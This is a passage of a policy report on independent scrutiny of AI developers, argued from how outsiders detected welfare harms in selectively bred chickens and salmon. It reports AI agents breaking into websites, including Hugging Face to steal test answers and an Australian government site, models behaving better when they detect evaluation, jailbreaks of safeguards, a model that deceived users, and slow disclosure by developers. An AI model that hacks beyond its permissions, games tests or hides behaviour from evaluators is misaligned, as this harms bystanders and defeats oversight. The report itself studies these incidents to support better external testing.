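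Small studies add to the risk of error. In *Keel bone fractures are more prevalent in White Leghorn hens*, Kittelsen, Gretarsson and colleagues (2021) sensibly looked for an effect of breeding by comparing a laying breed with the chicken's wild ancestor. But they examined only 116 birds, 53 of them hens, and called the work a pilot. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* reports estimates of tibial dyschondroplasia, a growth defect in the leg bone, ranging from 9.2% in an American experimental flock to 57% in a Danish study. Quoting just one of those figures can make the problem look minor or overwhelming. The Animal Welfare Committee found that many academic studies were short and used few animals in particular conditions.

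Funding and company ties do not reliably predict which bone studies favour breeders. The paper by Dunn and colleagues, which weakens the case against breeding, has co-authors from Lohmann Breeding. Hendrix Genetics supplied the hens for Duenk and colleagues, who still presented early laying as a possible cause. Kittelsen and colleagues included staff of a Norwegian meat and poultry research centre, but got a result that breeders would not have welcomed. The ties are a reason to look closely at the methods, but they do not show who was right.

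In all six harms with usable dates, outsiders were right that the animals were suffering, and in at least five they were right that breeding contributed. Breeding's role is least settled for hen fractures. Outsiders did worse at explaining the mechanism and at predicting whether breeders could fix the problem. These counts can't be read as a success rate, because the eight harms are on the list because people now take them seriously, and nobody has kept a matching list of false alarms.

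### What outsiders overlooked

None of the eight harms concerns fish, but the Animal Welfare Committee lists cataracts, deafness, skeletal defects and abnormal hearts among the reported effects of selecting salmon for faster growth. Only 61.8% of the young salmon that Scottish farms put to sea in 2022 were eventually slaughtered for food. The other 38.2% include escaped fish, culls and fish kept for breeding, and nobody knows how many of the deaths selective breeding caused. Even so, 38.2% is far higher than the 5–11% of chickens that died or needed culling in the Scottish trial.

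Fish are neglected partly for practical reasons. Scientists can seldom follow one salmon through a shoal the way they can watch one chicken walk, and they have done comparatively little research on how fish behave or feel pain. Sympathy probably matters too, because film of a limping chicken is likely to move viewers more than film of a deaf fish.

Behaviour has received less attention than injury even in birds and mammals. The Committee's literature review found a particular lack of evidence about behaviour and emotional state. Breeders can count sores or X-ray a bone, but an animal's behaviour also depends on its past experience, companions and housing. Injury counts can also miss problems, as they do in commercial turkeys. Breeding has made the males so much larger than the females that natural mating would injure the hens, so workers inseminate them by hand. Everyone in the trade knows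 this, but it doesn't appear in injury records because the birds never mate.

### What outside detection needed

Outsiders needed access to the animals before they could find harms. Knowles and his colleagues could survey lameness because producers let them into 176 flocks. Outsiders did not have the same access to the pure lines, and the long records of leg defects became public when the breeding companies chose to publish them. With access to farms, outsiders could show that birds were lame, but not whether the birds were getting genetically better or worse.

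They also needed a measure that other people could repeat. The gait score turned an impression that many chickens walked badly into a percentage. Without such a measure, a visible harm can go unrecognised for a long time. Scientists have studied hens' bones since the 1950s, but *A Descriptive Study of Keel Bone Fractures in Hens and Roosters* describes keel fractures as a concern that has grown mainly in the last decade. Several researchers can now check the same bone by X-raying live hens. Scientists still have no measure as simple for a pig's mood or a salmon's pain.

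Funding that did not depend on the results mattered most for detecting harms that cost firms nothing. For example, no breeding company had a commercial reason to commission the hunger experiments. Freedom to publish mattered as much as funding. Company scientists had larger samples and longer records than anyone outside, but for decades most of what they knew stayed within the industry.

Those four conditions were enough for somebody to discover a harm and make it public. Getting the people who could act to accept it also required someone who was obliged to respond, as the Danish Belgian Blue breeders were to a minister and their parent organisation. By 1993, scientists studying hunger in broiler breeder chickens had the birds, a test, public money and a journal, but nobody was obliged to reply to them.

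## What does this imply for independent scrutiny of AI developers?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) resemble breeding companies in two ways: their product passes through many hands, and they know more about its faults than anyone outside. A firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a large model on text and other data. Other firms build the model into chatbots, search engines and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Third-party evaluation is the testing of such a system by people who do not work for its developer. The livestock record suggests an argument for it with four premises:

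1. Much of the cost of a harm falls on someone other than the firm that could prevent it.
2. Many parties contribute to the harm, so none is clearly answerable for it.
3. Firms mainly measure what affects their own earnings.
4. In livestock breeding, outsiders measured harms that firms had left unmeasured or unpublished.

If the first three also hold for AI, outsiders probably have similar work to do. But this is an argument from analogy, so each premise needs checking against what has happened with AI.

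### Which hands does an AI model pass through?

Researchers have already applied the problem of many hands to AI, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recounts. This table's comparisons with the chicken trade are loose.

| Party | What it contributes | What it often cannot see | Nearest equivalent in the chicken trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Text, images and human ratings | How the developer uses them | None |
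| Model developer | The trained model and its safeguards | What other firms add later | Breeding company |
| Firms that adapt or deploy the model | Further training, instructions, links to other software | The training data and the model's inner workings | Multiplier, grower and meat company |
| Users | Requests, and decisions based on the answers | Instructions that firms have added | Shopper |
| Bystanders | Nothing | Almost everything | The chicken |
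| Regulators | Rules and enforcement | Whatever firms need not report | Farming ministry |

Every firm in an AI supply chain can change how the model behaves, whereas a farmer cannot change a bird's genes. A firm can do this easily with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. Each firm can add its own, often without the others knowing, according to *Position is Power* (2025). In a hypothetical case, a developer instructs its chatbot to keep answers short, and a news site that deploys the chatbot adds an instruction not to send readers elsewhere. Each instruction is harmless alone, but together they could leave a voter with one registration deadline, no mention of the exceptions and no link to the election office.

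Tracing a fault is hard even for a firm that wants to do it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a company that must explain each of its system's predictions but cannot probe the models it buys from others. It has to base its explanations on those its suppliers provide, and the errors accumulate. As a hypothetical example, if three firms in a row each add an explanation that is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. In livestock breeding, genes travel one way, from the pure lines to the farm, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that the output of a later AI component can feed back into an earlier one.

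The last party in the supply chain may still be responsible for the result, like the keeper of a lame chicken under Paragraph 29. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes regulated businesses that are supposed to manage the risks of the AI they use, even though some risks arise from combining several suppliers' work and appear only in use. It proposes that those businesses remain primarily responsible, but that regulation also recognise the firms that shaped the risk.

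EU law already applies further up the supply chain for AI than livestock law does for chickens. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the AI Act imposes duties on several parties and treats a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. The revised Product Liability Directive also makes manufacturers of defective software liable without proof of fault.

So the second premise holds for many AI products, but not for some of the most serious incidents of 2026. In those, a single company trained and ran the model, so there was little doubt about who was responsible. The company was still slow to tell the people affected, which suggests that clear responsibility isn't enough to produce disclosure.

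### Who pays for a fault?

Some AI faults harm users, who can switch to another product. A developer therefore has more reason to care about a wrong answer than a meat company has to care about a lame animal. But users can't respond to a fault they haven't noticed, and some of the people harmed are not users.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government website and accessed non-public data (Hashim, 2026, *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*). Australia had not asked for the research and had no way to opt out of the risk.

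OpenAI did face some consequences that summer. According to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026), it paused key parts of its training for two weeks after its agents hacked another company. It also apologised to Australia and arranged for its chief strategy officer to appear before the country's Parliament, but only after the prime minister had made the breach public. A firm in that position has a strong reason to prevent another break-in, but also some reason not to disclose one that has already happened. The first premise is therefore partly true, more so for bystanders than for paying customers.

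### Who found the problems of 2025 and 2026?

Outsiders could easily test chatbots on elections, because anyone can ask one how to vote and look up the right answer. In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test of seven AI services, using questions people commonly type into Google.

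The group's founder reported the results in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled voters, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one time in ten. The services failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

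Other tests produced different numbers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated. For the Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, analysed more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots and found that the chatbots failed to identify the voter's congressional district 48% of the time. These figures don't contradict one another, because they measure different things, but readers can't tell from them whether chatbots are improving. Lameness researchers had the gait score to track improvement, and Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, see an urgent need for better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI.

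An error rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison, just as a lameness rate is without a second strain. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. One expert thought a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with an ordinary search engine. In Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, researchers studying how answers vary between users said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

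Break-ins by AI agents are harder for the public to see. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers. They took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible at least a week after the trouble began, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. This table lists that incident and others from 2026.

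| What happened | Who made it public | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face | Confirmed it five days later |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data site in June | Australia's prime minister, in September | Learned of it in mid-August; told the agency on 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents tried to hack other websites, apparently from March | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Had disclosed no activity that early |
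| Google's models hacked other companies in May | The Wall Street Journal, in September | Discovered it in July |
| Anthropic's agents compromised at least three organisations | Anthropic, in July | Did not name them |
| An OpenAI model took unwanted actions during internal use | OpenAI, in July | Paused access and built new tests |

The dates for Hugging Face and Australia come mainly from *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). Outsiders made four of the six incidents public. This is not a reliable measure of how often outsiders expose incidents, because nobody can count the ones that remain secret.

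The Australian case looks most like the history of leg problems in broilers, because the company knew before the public did. The breach became public after 97 days. OpenAI took roughly 58 days to notice it and another 26 to tell the agency, by writing to a general email address. The prime minister spoke publicly about it 13 days later. OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give a full account first, and later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to be thorough is a fair reason for some delay, but it doesn't explain why the company's chief executive apparently did not mention the breach when meeting Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September.

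Governments also test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Its testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried. They also found that safeguards were improving, because the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of bypassing a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the improvement at about 40-fold. Buyers have more reason to believe this figure from a public body than they would if a developer had published it.

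Insiders have also found many problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-release tests missed and that staff saw only when they used the model. In September the company decided not to release another model because it tended to deceive users. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own agents in July, according to Smalley and Greig.

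That is a better record of publishing than the breeding companies had, and it weakens the third premise. AI developers measure many things that do not obviously raise their revenue, perhaps because their staff and customers worry about those things. But employees cannot always decide what the public hears. *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing 'sensitive' safety data* (*Information Age*, 2026) reports that some lost their jobs. On this evidence, insiders are often the first to notice a fault, and outsiders matter most for faults that appear in the finished product or that a developer has been slow to disclose.

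### What may outsiders test, and how deeply?

Dixon could buy her chicks from commercial hatcheries. Anyone can also open a chatbot account, but the terms of use may forbid the most useful tests. A researcher who checks whether a model will give instructions for a weapon looks much like a customer who wants the weapon. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues warned that researchers acting in good faith risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow responsible disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts.

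A year later, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed ways to handle flaws after someone finds them: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass each report to every firm it might concern. The last proposal directly addresses the problem of many hands. If two chatbots run on the same model, a fault in one may well exist in the other, but a tester who reports it to one company has no reason to expect the other to hear of it.

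Even a permitted test may not examine the product that people use. Anthropic objected that part of the voting test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, and the nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The National Chicken Council made a similar complaint about research pens. Developers could prevent such disputes by giving testers an interface that matches the public one.

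A tester who can only ask an AI model questions can show that an answer is wrong but usually can't show why. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need to examine a model's internal workings and the records of how its developer built it. A welfare scientist who can buy a breeder's chicks but can't see their pedigrees is similarly limited.

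The best example of deep access so far is the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Such a statement would have been useful in livestock research, where readers often could not tell whether a company had any say over publication.

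The arrangement was limited because six days is short for investigating an attack that involved thousands of actions, and because OpenAI decided who could investigate and for how long. OpenAI also published its own findings but left some matters undisclosed, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. No law required OpenAI to publish so much detail, as Platformer pointed out, so another developer could refuse such an inquiry.

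Evaluators also depend on whoever gives them access. A group that hopes to be invited back has some reason to be tactful in its first report, even if it takes no money. The voting test raises a different concern. Innovating for the Public Good does not sell chatbots, but the only attacks in its questions were on Democratic candidates, and the head of the firm that ran the test spoke of using the results to prepare "for AI strategies". Neither fact makes the error rates wrong, but both are reasons to publish every question and answer so that others can check them.

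### What did the law require by late 2026?

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and scheduled the European Commission's enforcement powers to begin in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

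That chapter applies to the most capable models. It asks developers to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. It also asks them to give outside evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate against those who test in good faith. Much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted is therefore in the code. But the developer still appoints the evaluators, and reports of serious incidents go to the Commission's AI Office rather than the public.

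California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and disclose how far they used third-party evaluators, though the law does not require them to use any. It also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

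The definition of those incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also count, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that copies government data but injures nobody seems to fall outside the first category and might fall outside the second. Prosecutors can still use older laws. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state is using *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* to test how well laws written for people can deal with breaches by AI after they happen.

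Britain relies on developers' cooperation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute offers to help developers agree on good practice and says it does not want to impose requirements. The institute is better placed than the Farm Animal Welfare Council was, because it runs its own tests. But it shares the Council's main weakness, since it cannot make a company act on what it finds.

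Voluntary promises to disclose problems have already shown their limits. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning actions its models take against their developers' intentions. The framework "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain". OpenAI disclosed several incidents that day, but not the Australian one, which it had known about for a month.

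### Does the comparison with livestock hold?

Unlike chickens, people can complain, which probably explains why some faults in chatbots become public within days. But each user sees only a few answers, so a voter who gets a wrong deadline cannot tell whether the error rate is one in three or one in a thousand. Similarly, growers saw lame birds every day, but it took a survey to establish what percentage were lame. Complaints are least useful when the victim doesn't know that an AI system was involved, as Hugging Face at first did not.

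Developers also publish test results, including bad ones. OpenAI reported that its o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions in a test about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. Breeding companies published nothing as unflattering about a current product. But OpenAI chose the test and could have left it out, just as Aviagen decided when outsiders could see its records of leg defects.

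A third difference is that a model may behave better when it detects a test, which makes AI harder to test than livestock. A lame bird doesn't walk better because it is being studied. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have become much more capable since then.

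Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. An evaluator would need about 30,000 test runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model detects nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those, the evaluator would need about 300,000. If the model does a million tasks a day once it is on sale, the fault will occur about 100 times a day.

Test recognition undermines developers' own tests as much as outsiders', so it isn't a reason to leave testing to insiders, but it does make shallow access less useful. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. If they do, records of what a model did in real use will become more valuable, and developers hold most of them. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not pursue greater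 capability if it makes AI impossible to scrutinise.

Giving outsiders access can also do harm. Someone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could leak them, which would be far more dangerous than leaking a poultry breeder's pedigree records. Testing is also risky. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). By October it had resumed most of the work. The incident is a good reason to put strict conditions on outside testing, but not to leave testing to developers, whose own tests had gone wrong in the same way.

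The most serious objection may be that outside scrutiny is too slow. Outsiders took about 45 years to detect lameness in broilers, and an AI model may be obsolete within a year. Yet the voting test took months, and the Australian breach became public in 97 days, because AI faults leave digital traces and millions of people use the products. Detection seems to be speeding up along with the technology. The greater danger is that a model will have left the market by the time outsiders publish a finding about it, so the developer can reply that the new model is different. Aviagen could make a similar reply to any study of the Ross 308 that is more than a few years old.

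### What arrangements would help?

Five arrangements seem worth copying or adapting from the livestock record. Each is an inference from that record except where a named source or existing law supports it.

For each AI product, one named firm should have to investigate reported faults and answer for them. The obvious choice is the firm the user deals with, unless it can show that the fault came from a supplier. It could test this in the same way that breed was separated from housing, by running the same model without its own additions and then running those additions on a different model. This proposal is wholly an inference. The main objection is that some faults come only from the combination, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* considers it incoherent to hold one member responsible for the whole. That is a good objection to making one firm pay for everything, but it has less force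 against making one firm find out what happened. A firm with that duty would also have a reason to demand better records from its suppliers.

**Access by right.** Longpre and colleagues' proposals and the EU code both support a right to test public products in good faith. The case for extending that right to internal records is an inference from the trouble scientists had in studying pure lines. Developers can fairly object that wide access would expose secrets and help attackers. They can address this by granting deeper access to fewer people, on the company's premises if necessary, as OpenAI did for METR. In 2004, the Farm Animal Welfare Council suggested binding confidentiality agreements for the same purpose. Such agreements should protect trade secrets without letting the company suppress findings.

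Developers could pay into a common fund for evaluations, and a public body, rather than the developer, could choose who evaluates each model. Nobody in livestock breeding tried this, so the case for it rests on what went wrong without it. Thompson's conflict between knowledge and independence would arise here too, because few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for developers or hope to. Rotating assignments and publishing evaluators' interests would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

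The Council proposed following new types of animal for five years, but few AI models last that long. It makes more sense to follow a service, such as a chatbot's answers about voting, and ask the same questions every month whichever model is behind it. The EU code and the AI Security Institute's practice already support testing after release, but the fixed monthly series is this report's inference. Developers could learn to pass a fixed set of questions, so evaluators would need to keep some of them secret. Monitoring real conversations would reveal more but threaten users' privacy, so developers should probably do it themselves, with outsiders checking samples that users have agreed to share.

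Outsiders who reported breeding harms often waited years for a reply or had no right to one. A developer that receives a credible report could be required to respond within 30 days by accepting it, disputing it with evidence or explaining what it still needs to find out. The deadline is an inference, though Longpre and colleagues' standard flaw reports would make it easier to apply. Companies would object that trivial or automated complaints might overwhelm them, and that a public reply could reveal a weakness before they had fixed it. A report should therefore qualify only if someone else can reproduce the fault, and a regulator could let the company delay publishing the technical details. This rule would not have covered the Australian breach, which OpenAI found itself. A developer that discovers such a breach should have a separate deadline for telling the victim, perhaps the 15 days that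 SB 53 allows for telling the state.
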